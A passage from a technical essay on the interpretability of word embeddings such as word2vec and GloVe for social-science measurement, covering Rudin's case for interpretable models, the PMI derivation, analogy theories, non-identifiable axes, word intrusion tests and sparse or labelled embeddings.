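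Static embeddings also have problems on the first criterion. Plisiecki acknowledges that a few directions can dominate a static space and distort its similarities, though researchers can often correct this with a simple calculation after training. On the fourth criterion, Plisiecki cites research in which large language models that were better at predicting the next word also matched people's brain activity more closely. Plisiecki replies that understanding a text also involves grammar and context, so this match doesn't show that a model represents meaning separately from these. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which kind of embedding is more like human thought.

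Plisiecki's case also differs from the black-box objection. In the essay, interpretability means being able to trace a vector to words, which a person can do without knowing how the model produced the vector. A network whose workings nobody understood could satisfy all four criteria, so Plisiecki doesn't ask researchers to give up deep models. The essay's proposals include mathematical transformations that would make contextual embeddings easier to use for measurement, and "meaning atlases", collections of phrases and definitions that could serve as landmarks in those embeddings.

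### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a more general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep networks tend to be too complicated.

The next premise is that people who make serious decisions with a model need to be able to find its mistakes. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error, and a judge can't see how that error affects the prediction.

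Rudin argues that explaining a black box with a second, simpler model doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, people could use it instead of the original. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an approximation can use race even if the original does not.

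The remaining premise is that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS. Rudin suspects that such cases are common, since limited data usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes one that people can understand. It follows that people should use an interpretable model whenever it performs as well as the black box.

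Other researchers dispute parts of this. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that many real problems are too complex for models simple enough to understand directly. *No silver bullet* argues that even for models like decision trees, the explanations people find by inspection can include many irrelevant features, so a computer should work out the explanations for these models too.

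### Whether the argument covers word embeddings

Rudin makes the claim about accuracy most firmly for "structured data with meaningful features", such as a person's age or number of earlier arrests. Rudin extends it to images too, but the interpretable models for images are deep networks with understandable parts built in. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) class text with images and sound as raw data, in which a single word or pixel "is not useful on its own". They accept that neural networks currently have an advantage on such data, but add that interpretable neural networks need not be less accurate than opaque ones. For text they suggest "disentangled" neural networks, whose designers try to make separate parts of the network stand for separate concepts, or models that reason from similar past cases. Their remedy for an opaque text model is a more understandable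 neural network, not necessarily a shallower one. Anyone using Rudin's argument to support word2vec would first have to show that word2vec answers the question at hand as well as a deep model does.

It is also doubtful that word2vec is interpretable in Rudin's sense. Rudin offers no single definition, but says that an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or reflects what people know about the subject. Word2vec does have a restricted form, since its scores are simple sums. But Rudin's main examples are *sparse*, meaning that they use only a few variables, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A word2vec vector has hundreds of unlabeled numbers. Rudin's team once used data that included written repair tickets to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, and got its best results from sparse models with meaningful variables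 that the team had built itself. The equivalent for a newspaper archive would be a short list of weighted words. Anyone who applied Rudin's standard strictly might reject word2vec as well as the deep network.

One of Rudin's examples, a network built by Chen, Li and others to identify birds, is closer to an embedding. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so they show how it reached that answer. Word2vec never compares a word with its nearest neighbours, so a list of those neighbours isn't the same kind of explanation, although it looks like one. This matters less to a sociologist whose result is the cosine similarity itself, because there is no further decision to explain. The sociologist still has to show that the similarity measures a cultural association,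 which Rudin's argument doesn't address.

A study of how a newspaper writes about obesity also has lower stakes than the decisions that mainly concern Rudin, such as those about bail and medical treatment. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions. But Rudin also wants interpretable models so that people can find faults in them, and this reason does apply to research. In one medical case, a network had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. An embedding can pick up similar accidental patterns, as with the weekly recipe, and its users would want to notice them.

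Part of Rudin's advice would even be harmful in such a study. Rudin sees an advantage in having several equally accurate models, because an expert can choose the one that is easiest to interpret. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict arrests. But for a sociologist, the associations in the model are the result. If ten runs of word2vec give ten different lists of neighbours for *obese*, and the sociologist keeps the list that makes the most sense, the finding will partly reflect what the sociologist expected.

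## What can be explained about how a shallow embedding is made

Nobody can check the billions of small adjustments made in training a word2vec model, but mathematicians can work out their end result. If the vectors are long enough, anyone can calculate that result by counting words. This is the best evidence that shallow embedding models are less opaque than deep networks. But the calculation rests on assumptions, and the main one, that the vectors are long enough, doesn't hold for vectors of the usual length.

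### The training objective

For each true pair of a word w and a neighbour c, skip-gram draws k random words c′ to make false pairs with w. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

log σ(w·c) + k E[log σ(−w·c′)]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over the random draws, in which common words come up more often than rare ones. The term log σ(w·c) is high when the model assigns the true pair a high probability of being true, and log σ(−w·c′) is high when it assigns the false pair a low one. Without false pairs, the program could get as close to a perfect score as it liked by making every dot product large and positive.

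### From the objective to a count

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out which dot products maximize the objective.

Suppose a text yields D true pairs. N(w) of them contain the word w, N(c) contain the neighbour c, and N(w,c) contain both. The program therefore meets w and c as a true pair N(w,c) times. It also makes k false pairs for each of the N(w) pairs that contain w, and it picks c for a fraction N(c)/D of these, so it meets the same two words as a false pair about k N(w) N(c)/D times. If x is the dot product w·c, the part of the objective that depends on x is

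N(w,c) log σ(x) + [k N(w) N(c)/D] log σ(−x)

The next step needs an assumption: the vectors have enough dimensions for each pair to take whatever dot product suits it best, regardless of all the other pairs. One can then find the best x for each pair separately. The expression reaches its maximum where its slope is zero, which is where

N(w,c) σ(−x) = [k N(w) N(c)/D] σ(x)

Since σ(x) divided by σ(−x) equals e^x, this becomes

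e^x = N(w,c) D / [k N(w) N(c)]

Without the k, the right-hand side is the number of times the words occur together divided by the number that chance would predict. The logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, so

w·c = PMI(w,c) − log k

For example, suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs. *Apricot* is the word in 100 of them, *jam* is the neighbour in 200, and 20 pairs consist of *apricot* and *jam*. We would expect 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 such pairs by chance, so the ratio is 20 / 2 = 10 and the PMI is log 10, or about 2.303. With k = 5, the best dot product is log 10 − log 5 = log 2, or about 0.693.

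The sigmoid turns 0.693 into a probability of two thirds. This is right because the program processes *apricot* and *jam* 20 times as a true pair and about 10 times as a false one.

The formula also predicts how a change in the text would affect the dot product. Suppose that 10 of the 20 pairs came from a recipe that a newspaper kept reprinting. If a researcher deleted only those 10 pairs, the ratio would fall to 5.84 and the dot product to 0.156.

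A dot product doesn't mean much unless one knows k, the number of false pairs for every true one. If k were 15 instead of 5, the best dot product for *apricot* and *jam* would be −0.405, even though the words would still occur together ten times as often as chance predicts.

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, fits the logarithm of the count itself:

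w·c + b_w + b_c = log N(w,c)

The program learns the numbers b_w and b_c along with the vectors. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan point out in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that if b_w were log N(w) and b_c were log N(c), GloVe would be fitting its dot products to PMI minus log D, which is almost what word2vec fits. The dot product for *apricot* and *jam* would then be −6.9. But GloVe can learn other values for b_w and b_c, so its dot products have no fixed relation to PMI. It also ignores pairs that never occur together, whereas word2vec learns about them from the false pairs.

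### Too few dimensions

Real vectors are much too short for the formula to hold exactly. Levy and Goldberg tested it on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives a table of about 36 billion word-neighbour pairs. With vectors of 100 numbers, the model has only 38 million numbers to reproduce that table. For k = 5, they found that the objective after training fell short of its best possible value by 39% with 100 dimensions, 36% with 500 and 7% with 1,000.

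When the model can't get every dot product right, errors on common pairs increase the training loss more than errors on rare ones. The formula therefore still gives the target for each dot product, but not its final value.

Getting closer to the best value of word2vec's training objective doesn't necessarily make the vectors more useful. Levy and Goldberg built a table of PMI minus log k by counting, and replaced its negative entries with zero. For k = 5, this table came within 0.0001% of the best value. It did slightly better than word2vec on a mixed set of analogy questions about grammar and meaning, but on a set about grammar alone it scored only 47%, compared with 62% for word2vec with 1,000 dimensions. Closeness to the optimum therefore doesn't explain why word2vec is good at grammar.

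The theorem also covers only the dot product of a word with a neighbour, whereas sociologists compare words with words. Words with similar neighbours would plausibly get similar vectors, but Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that training has this effect.

### Why word pairs form parallelograms

Relating word vectors to co-occurrence counts doesn't by itself explain how they capture meaning. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, writes that embeddings were known to reflect co-occurrence statistics, "but how they capture semantic meaning has been largely unclear". Much of the theoretical work focuses on analogies. The vector difference from *man* to *woman* is roughly the same as the difference from *king* to *queen*, so the four word vectors form an approximate parallelogram, although the training objective doesn't explicitly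 require one.

"GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" suggested comparing two words by the ratios of how often other words appear near each of them. Words such as *food* are about as common near *king* as near *queen*, while *Henry* is more common near *king* and *Elizabeth* near *queen*. If the ratios are about the same for *man* and *woman*, then subtracting the PMI values for *queen* from those for *king* gives about the same list of numbers as subtracting those for *woman* from those for *man*. The four words therefore already form an approximate parallelogram in a full table of PMI values. It is harder to explain why the parallelogram remains when the program reduces the table to a few hundred dimensions.

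Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, start from a simple model of how people produce text. A vector that represents the current topic drifts slowly through the space. At each step, the writer picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to e raised to the dot product of the topic and the word's vector. Arora and colleagues also assume that the word vectors point about equally in all directions. From this they derive two approximate formulas, where |w| is the length of a vector, d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant:

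log p(w) = |w|²/2d − log Z

log p(w,w′) = |w + w′|²/2d − 2 log Z

PMI is log p(w,w′) minus log p(w) and log p(w′). The constant cancels, and since |w + w′|² − |w|² − |w′|² equals 2 w·w′, what remains is

PMI(w,w′) = w·w′/d

Unlike Levy and Goldberg's result, this one is meant for short vectors, but it is only approximate. When Arora and colleagues trained vectors to fit PMI directly, the average error was 17%. Solving an analogy involves six dot products, and the best answer usually scores only slightly higher than the second best, so errors of this size could easily produce the wrong word.

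This rarely happens because, according to Arora and colleagues, low-dimensional vectors average out the errors. The difference between the vectors for *king* and *queen* has only a few hundred numbers, but it has to fit a separate equation for each word in the vocabulary. It can't match the separate error in each equation, so the errors largely cancel. Arora and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the vocabulary. With 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, this reduces the error to about a fifteenth.

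The proof assumes that the topic alone determines the probability of each word, so its model of writing has no grammar. It also assumes that the ratios for *king* and *queen* resemble those for *man* and *woman*, a fact about texts that it does not explain. The assumption about directions held up well when Arora and colleagues tested it on their own vectors. For 1,000 random topics, the quantity that should equal Z was mostly within 10% of its average. But they had trained those vectors with an objective derived from their theory, not with word2vec's.

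In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) rely on paraphrase instead of the assumption about directions. By their definition, *king* and *woman* together paraphrase *man* and *queen* together if the words around each pair have the same distribution. If the paraphrase is close and certain other dependencies between the words balance out, the PMI values form a parallelogram. To extend this result to word2vec, they also assume that its vectors are a linear transformation of the PMI values.

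Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this on a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. The linear transformation worked moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the predicted and actual vectors, but the paraphrases didn't work. Only 16% of the combinations they needed, such as *king* and *woman*, ever occurred within the same five-word window, yet word2vec trained with that window did as well on analogies as expected. Allen and Hospedales had foreseen that combinations could be missing and restricted their theory to windows large enough to avoid this, but Fournier and Dunbar also looked at the combinations that did occur. If paraphrase explained the analogies, *man* and *queen* should be among the closest matches for *king* and *woman*. But when they ranked 100 million possible word pairs by closeness, the correct pair typically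 came in the millions.

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed another explanation, which links PMI to the distances between word vectors. According to Fournier and Dunbar, this explanation requires all four words to lie in one plane. Every parallelogram lies in a plane, so this condition is part of what needs explaining. Fournier and Dunbar also doubt that the condition holds, because the steps between matched words are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than chance would produce.

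### The order in which word2vec learns

Levy and Goldberg found the exact optimum for a model with unlimited dimensions. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) simplified the objective and then found the exact solution for a limited number of dimensions, including the path that training takes to reach it.

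They made four simplifications:

- They replaced the logarithm of the sigmoid with a simpler curve that matches it near zero. For a true pair with dot product x, the penalty −log σ(x) becomes 0.693 − x/2 + x²/8. At x = 0.693, this gives 0.407 instead of 0.405. At x = −5, it gives 6.3 instead of 5.0, so the approximation is good only for small dot products.
- They weighted the pairs so that an error costs the same whether the words are common or rare.
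- They gave each word one vector for both of its roles, instead of separate vectors as a word and as a neighbour.
- They assumed that training starts from tiny random numbers and uses the whole text at every small step.

With these changes, training amounts to approximating a table of numbers as closely as possible. If two words occur together r times as often as chance predicts, their entry in the table is

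2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

For *apricot* and *jam*, where r is 10, this is 1.64. It is 0 for words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and −2 for words that never occur together, whose PMI is minus infinity. This difference matters because the standard way of compressing a table treats all errors alike, so on a PMI table it mostly reduces errors on pairs that hardly ever occur.

Any table of this kind is a sum of patterns, which mathematicians call eigenvectors. Each pattern gives every word a score, and it adds to the entry for two words by multiplying their scores together and then by the pattern's strength. A model with 200 dimensions learns the 200 strongest patterns. It learns them one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern of strength λ takes a time of about

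(1/λ) log(λ/s²)

where s measures the size of the starting numbers. Since s is tiny, a pattern half as strong takes nearly twice as long. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using shorter vectors, because both leave out the weaker patterns.

Karkada and colleagues trained their simplified model and word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 dimensions. The strongest patterns in both matched common subjects of Wikipedia articles. The words closest to the strongest pattern were personal names such as *Jones*, *Scott* and *Frank*, which suggests biography. Words about government came next, followed by words about geography, such as *adjacent* and *located*. Around the hundredth pattern, the words no longer had an obvious subject.

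The table below shows how the vectors performed on analogies and on MEN, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity. A score of 1 on MEN means perfect agreement with the human ranking.

| How the vectors were made | Analogies correct | Agreement with people (MEN) |
|---|---|---|
| Training word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Training the simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Calculating the simplified model's end point from counts | 66.3% | 0.755 |
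| Compressing a PMI table with negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Compressing a PMI table | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The most important result for the question of opacity is that useful word vectors can be calculated from counts, without training a network. A researcher can count how often words occur together, apply a formula and a standard compression method, and get vectors that perform nearly as well as word2vec's. The calculation took about ten minutes on a home computer's graphics card.

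The match with word2vec isn't perfect, because in real training the patterns mix slightly instead of arriving one by one. When Karkada and colleagues tested the simplifications separately, they found that the new curve hardly affected the order of learning, and that the neat steps came from giving every pair the same weight. Without some restriction like this on the weights, they can't say which patterns the model learns. They also say their derivation for random starting numbers still needs a rigorous proof.

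Their theory predicts that every run ends with the same dot products, but Sivaraman and colleagues found differences between runs in small collections. Real training uses random batches and stops after a limited time, so a researcher can't use a theory of the ideal end point to work out how far a particular run is from it.

The theory also explains analogies differently. The average step from verb forms like *going* to forms like *went* consists mostly of a few strong patterns, many of them related to history or change over time. Individual word pairs add noise. During training, the model first learns the patterns that matter for the analogy and later learns mostly noise. The predicted position for the missing word then moves away from the correct one, but the other words spread out too, so the correct word can still be the nearest. Without assuming that the vectors point equally in all directions,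 this explains how parallelograms arise from the counts, but not why people write in a way that produces those counts.

### Settings that change the result

Anyone who runs word2vec has to choose several settings that affect what the vectors capture. One is how to draw the false pairs. Word2vec normally raises each word's count to the power of 0.75, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. Another is how to treat distance. With a window of five words, the weight falls in equal steps from full for the adjacent word to one fifth for the fifth word away. Word2vec can also delete many occurrences of very common words before training starts.

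Levy and colleagues (2015) noticed that some of the papers on these methods didn't mention settings that were built into the code. They applied these settings to older counting methods where possible, and compared 672 sets of vectors trained on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The best settings improved results over plain settings by about 6 points on average, and by as much as 15.7. Choosing the right settings often mattered more than choosing the right method. Once every method could use good settings, word2vec had no consistent advantage over counting, except on analogies about grammar.

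Most of these settings have a simple effect on the formula, so they don't make word2vec opaque. For instance, raising the counts to the power of 0.75 lowers the PMI of rare neighbours, which would otherwise be too high. But we can't tell from theory which settings are best. Levy and colleagues found that the mathematically standard way of getting word vectors from a compressed table did clearly worse than two variants, and had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

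Their results also weaken the case for word2vec as the transparent option. If a table of counts compares words about as well as word2vec does, a researcher who cares most about transparency could use the table instead, since each of its columns is labelled with a word.

### A cone of vectors

Even when the settings are known, the vectors can be arranged in a way few users would expect. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that word2vec's word vectors all point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone, and that its neighbour vectors point the opposite way. GloVe's vectors, trained on the same text, aren't arranged this way.

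The false pairs cause the two sets of vectors to separate early in training. All dot products start close to zero, so the model gives every pair a probability of about one half of being true. Each false pair therefore pushes its two vectors apart about as hard as a true pair pulls its own together, and there are k false pairs for every true one. When Mimno and Thompson raised k from 1 to 15, training ten models at each value, the word vectors became more closely aligned.

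Levy and Goldberg's formula also implies that a word's vector should point away from the neighbour vector of an unrelated word. Two words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a PMI of zero, so their best dot product is −log k, or −1.61 for k = 5. But most users never see the neighbour vectors, and they can't tell from the formula that the word vectors will share a direction.

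The cone conflicts with Arora and colleagues' assumption that vectors point equally in all directions, so their proof doesn't fully apply to word2vec. Karkada and colleagues can't explain the separation, because their model gives each word only one vector. The cone seems to do little harm in practice. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector slightly improved agreement with human similarity ratings on one test and slightly reduced it on another. Mimno and Thompson didn't know why the effect was so small.

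### What theory can say about a recurrent network

A recurrent network also has a known ideal, the true probability of each next word, but nobody can calculate it from counts, as they can word2vec's ideal. The recurrent network's ideal also specifies only the output, not the hidden state.

Theories of training don't carry over easily to recurrent networks either. Karkada and colleagues could solve their model because it has no non-linear function between its layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that even for non-linear networks with two layers, the training dynamics "generally remain analytically intractable". A recurrent network applies the non-linear function tanh again at every word. Researchers have made progress on restricted kinds of recurrent network. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), for example, deals with networks whose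 recurrent weights are built from only a few patterns, a restriction that ordinary language models don't have.

Researchers know the order in which recurrent language models learn mostly from observation. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) compared a language model's internal states at different points in training with those of other networks, including one that labels parts of speech. They found that the model learned parts of speech before topics. They had to train the deep network to discover this, whereas Karkada and colleagues could calculate the order for the simplified word2vec model from the counts before training started.

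The difference would matter to a sociologist who suspects that a reprinted recipe has distorted the results. With word vectors calculated from counts, the sociologist could remove the recipe, repeat the calculation in minutes and know that any change came from the text. With a recurrent network, the sociologist would have to train it again, probably several times, because different random starting numbers alone can make two networks differ.

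## Whether the numbers in a word vector mean anything

Someone who calculates word vectors from counts knows where every number came from, but still can't say what the 217th number in the vector for *apricot* measures. Usually it doesn't measure anything, because training only constrains the dot products between words and their neighbours, and infinitely many sets of vectors give the same dot products.

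### The same predictions from different vectors

Reversing signs is only one way to change the vectors without changing any dot product. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, describe the general case. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another by making each new number a weighted sum of the old ones. Take any matrix A whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every word vector by A, and every neighbour vector by A^(−T), which is the matrix that undoes A with its rows and columns swapped. The new dot product of a word w and a neighbour c is

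(A w)·(A^(−T) c) = w^T A^T A^(−T) c = w·c

because the two matrices in the middle cancel. Every prediction therefore stays the same.

For example, if A triples the first number of each word vector and leaves the second unchanged, the first number of each neighbour vector is divided by 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *apricot* | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| *peach* | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| *jam* as a neighbour | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1) |
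| Dot product of *apricot* and *jam* | 3 | 3 |
| Dot product of *peach* and *jam* | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of *apricot* and *peach* | 0 | 0.8 |

The model makes exactly the same predictions as before, but two words whose cosine similarity was 0 are now very similar by that measure. If A divided the first number by 3 instead of tripling it, their cosine would be −0.8. Other multipliers could give any cosine between −1 and 1.

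Some matrices preserve cosines. Rotating both word vectors clockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0) for *apricot* and (0, −1.41) for *peach*, which are still at a right angle. But the first number, which was 1 for both words before the rotation, now differs between them.

With 300 dimensions, A contains 90,000 numbers, and almost any choice of them is allowed. Carrington and colleagues attribute 44,850 of these degrees of freedom to rotations and one to scaling all the vectors by the same factor. The remaining 45,149 change the cosines.

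The same argument applies to GloVe and to older methods that compress a table of counts. It helps explain why Levy and colleagues found no theoretical reason why the standard way of getting vectors from a compressed table performs poorly. The variants that did better stretch the axes by different amounts, but all of these versions reproduce the compressed table equally well, so their fit to the table can't determine which is best for comparing words. In some of Carrington and colleagues' tests, stretching the axes by arbitrary amounts worked better than the usual choice.

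### What training settles

The starting point of a training run helps determine which set of vectors it ends with. Suppose word2vec is adjusting a word whose first number is a and a neighbour whose first number is b. It changes each number in proportion to the other, so with a small step s, a becomes a + sb and b becomes b + sa. Both squares therefore change by 2sab, apart from a tiny term in s². If both tables start with tiny numbers, the squared first numbers of all the words will add up to roughly the same total as those of all the neighbours.

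Tripling the words' first numbers and dividing the neighbours' by 3 would upset this balance, so training doesn't normally produce such vectors. Similar reasoning about pairs of positions rules out every other change except rotations. The cosines in a trained word2vec model are therefore less arbitrary than the algebra suggests. But the way the program takes its steps determines these cosines, and this doesn't guarantee that they are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

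Regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that many programs add to the training objective, can also limit the freedom. Standard word2vec doesn't use it. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied two common penalties in simple models that recommend items to users. One penalty applies to the product of the user and item tables, which stretching the axes doesn't change, so the cosines remain arbitrary. In an extreme case, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. The other penalty applies to each table separately, which leaves only rotations free and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these unique cosines give the best measure of similarity.

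*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem lies in training a model on dot products and then comparing its vectors by cosine. The problem disappears if all vectors are kept at length 1 during training. Shortening (3, 1) and (3, −1) to length 1 afterwards leaves their cosine at 0.8, because cosine ignores length. The paper accepts that caution is right for models trained on dot products, which include word2vec.

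Neither small starting numbers nor a penalty on each table fixes the direction of the axes, so Arseniev-Koehler and Foster are right to call them arbitrary. The 217th number in one run has no particular relation to the 217th number in the next. Averaging the vectors from many runs doesn't solve this. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) points out that the average over all equally good solutions is zero, because every solution has a counterpart with all the signs reversed.

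Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove the freedom completely by fixing as many neighbour vectors as there are dimensions. They prove that this doesn't restrict what the model can predict, and that almost any fixed values will do. Their aim is to measure uncertainty, but the proof also provides a way to label the axes. Suppose that, in a model with 300 dimensions, the neighbour vector for *jam* has a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, the one for *bread* has its 1 in the second position, and so on for 300 words. The first number in any word's vector is then its dot product with the neighbour vector for *jam*. A researcher could rewrite a finished word2vec model in this way without changing any predictions, provided that none of the 300 original neighbour vectors is a linear combination of the others. But the rewriting would usually change the cosines between words, which are the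 similarities most people use the model for.

### The word intrusion test

Training doesn't require the numbers to mean anything, but some of them might. Researchers check this with the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of texts. The experimenter picks one position in the vectors, sorts the vocabulary from highest to lowest by the number in that position, and takes the top four words. A fifth word, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of the list but ranks in the top 10% for some other position. People see the five words in random order and try to find the intruder.

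*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine* and *identity*, where *identity* is the intruder. If the other four words have something in common, the intruder should stand out. Someone who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gave the test to paid online workers, using GloVe and word2vec vectors with 300 numbers each. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was the intruder 23% of the time for GloVe and 26% for word2vec. With 300 questions, guessing would usually score between 15% and 25%, so word2vec did only slightly better than chance and GloVe may have done no better.

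The workers weren't answering entirely at random, however. All three chose the same word in 22% of the GloVe questions and 18% of the word2vec questions, compared with the 4% that independent guessing would produce. They seem to have shared some idea of which word looked odd, but they seldom picked the intruder.

The word lists are just as hard to interpret. Word2vec's vector for *mathematics* has one of its largest numbers in a position whose top words are *leukemia*, *enterprises*, *wingspan*, *info* and *booker*. Subramanian and colleagues stress that the vectors can still capture meaning, since words close to each other in the space form sensible groups.

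### Vectors with mostly zeros

One way to get more readable numbers is to favor vectors with many zeros, because this makes some axes better than others. Before the 45-degree rotation, the vectors for *apricot* and *peach* were (1, 1) and (1, −1). Ignoring signs, their entries add up to 4 before the rotation and 2.83 after it. A program that minimizes this total will therefore produce the rotated version, even though the cosine is the same.

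In 2012, Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell applied this idea in their non-negative sparse embeddings, which they calculated from a table of co-occurrence counts. Most of the numbers in these vectors are zero, and none are negative. Excluding negative numbers has some basis in how people describe things. As Subramanian and colleagues put it, someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty.

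Faruqui and colleagues started with finished word vectors instead. Their program finds a set of, say, 3,000 basic vectors and rebuilds each word's vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights become the word's new vector. The program keeps both the rebuilding error and the weights small, which makes most of the weights zero.

SPINE does something similar with a small neural network, a sparse autoencoder of the kind that researchers later applied to large language models. The network turns each vector of 300 numbers into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and is trained to reconstruct the original vector from them. Training penalizes the network if any of the 1,000 numbers is active for too many words. It also penalizes values in between, such as 0.5, so most numbers end up close to 0 or 1.

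The table shows how often people found the intruder. Faruqui and colleagues' figures are averages over four types of starting vectors, including GloVe and skip-gram.

| Vectors | Faruqui and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues, from GloVe | Subramanian and colleagues, from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors | 71% | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | Not tested | 68% | 75% |

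The two teams' results for standard vectors differ so much partly because they tested different positions. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 positions whose numbers varied most from word to word in each type of vector. Subramanian's team tested a random sample of positions in the sparse vectors and all 300 positions in the standard vectors. A few positions in a standard vector may therefore be fairly readable even though most are not.

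The setup of the comparison between the two sparse methods somewhat favors SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues gave both methods 1,000 numbers per word, although Faruqui's team had chosen 3,000 for GloVe and skip-gram. Subramanian's team also tuned SPINE with an automatic measure of how well the top words fit together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures, while Faruqui's team had tuned their method to match human similarity ratings.

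SPINE's positions look much more like topics. For *internet*, one position's top words include *browser*, *app* and *downloads*, and another's include *hacker*, *spam* and *pornographic*. But a vector can be hard to read even if each position is readable. Faruqui's skip-gram vectors are 92% zeros, which still leaves about 240 nonzero numbers for a typical word. That is far more than the handful of variables in Rudin's examples of interpretable models.

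Sparse vectors can also be worse at comparing words. Making word2vec vectors sparse with SPINE lowered their correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.68 to 0.63. Accuracy rose from 88% to 92% in classifying questions, but fell from 73.5% to 72.7% in judging whether film reviews were positive. When Subramanian and colleagues tried 2,000 or more numbers per word, the positions became easier to interpret but the vectors did much worse on tasks like these.

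### Axes that people choose

Another approach is to name the axes in advance. *The POLAR Framework* (2020) describes a way to convert finished word vectors into positions on scales between opposites, such as good and bad. Psychologists have long used such scales in questionnaires to find out what people associate with a word. The conversion reduces accuracy in later tasks only slightly.

The original method gives a word the same position in every sentence. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) extends it to BERT, a transformer that computes contextual embeddings. It uses 1,763 pairs of opposites from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words, often with example sentences. For *right* as the opposite of *left*, it averages the vectors BERT computes for *right* in example sentences for that sense. It does the same for *left*, and the difference between the two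 averages is the scale. *Right* in the sense of correct gets a separate scale, with *wrong* at the other end.

Engler and colleagues tested the scales by showing people a word in context and asking them to choose the five of ten scales that described it best. Five of the ten were the scales on which the word had its most extreme scores, and the other five came at random from the lower half of the ranking. People's choices included the top-ranked scale 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and both of the top two 56% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. This shows that the highest-ranked scales usually suit a word better than low-ranked ones, but it doesn't show that they are the best of the 1,763.

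Even a clear label can be misleading. *Doctor* scored strongly towards *guilty* on the scale from innocent to guilty, perhaps because innocent doctors rarely make the news. A word's score for guilt can also change when other scales are added or removed, even though BERT's own vector for the word stays the same. That vector has only 768 numbers, so there are infinitely many ways to rebuild it from 1,763 scales, and the method uses the one with the smallest scores overall.

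SensePOLAR also weakens the argument that readable axes are a reason to prefer shallow models. Researchers can add named scales to a deep model's vectors too, and doing so hardly affected performance in this case. On a test of finding answers in a text, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 86.92% to 86.85%. Losses were larger, around 5%, on some tasks with little training data.

### Several senses in one vector

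A static embedding also combines all the senses of a word in a single vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that it does so in a fairly simple way. Imagine that someone went through a text and marked every *bank* as either *bank1*, for money, or *bank2*, for rivers. Training could then produce a separate vector for each. According to their theory, the ordinary vector for *bank* is approximately the average of these two, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

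v(bank) ≈ [f1/(f1 + f2)] v(bank1) + [f2/(f1 + f2)] v(bank2)

where f1 and f2 are the numbers of occurrences.

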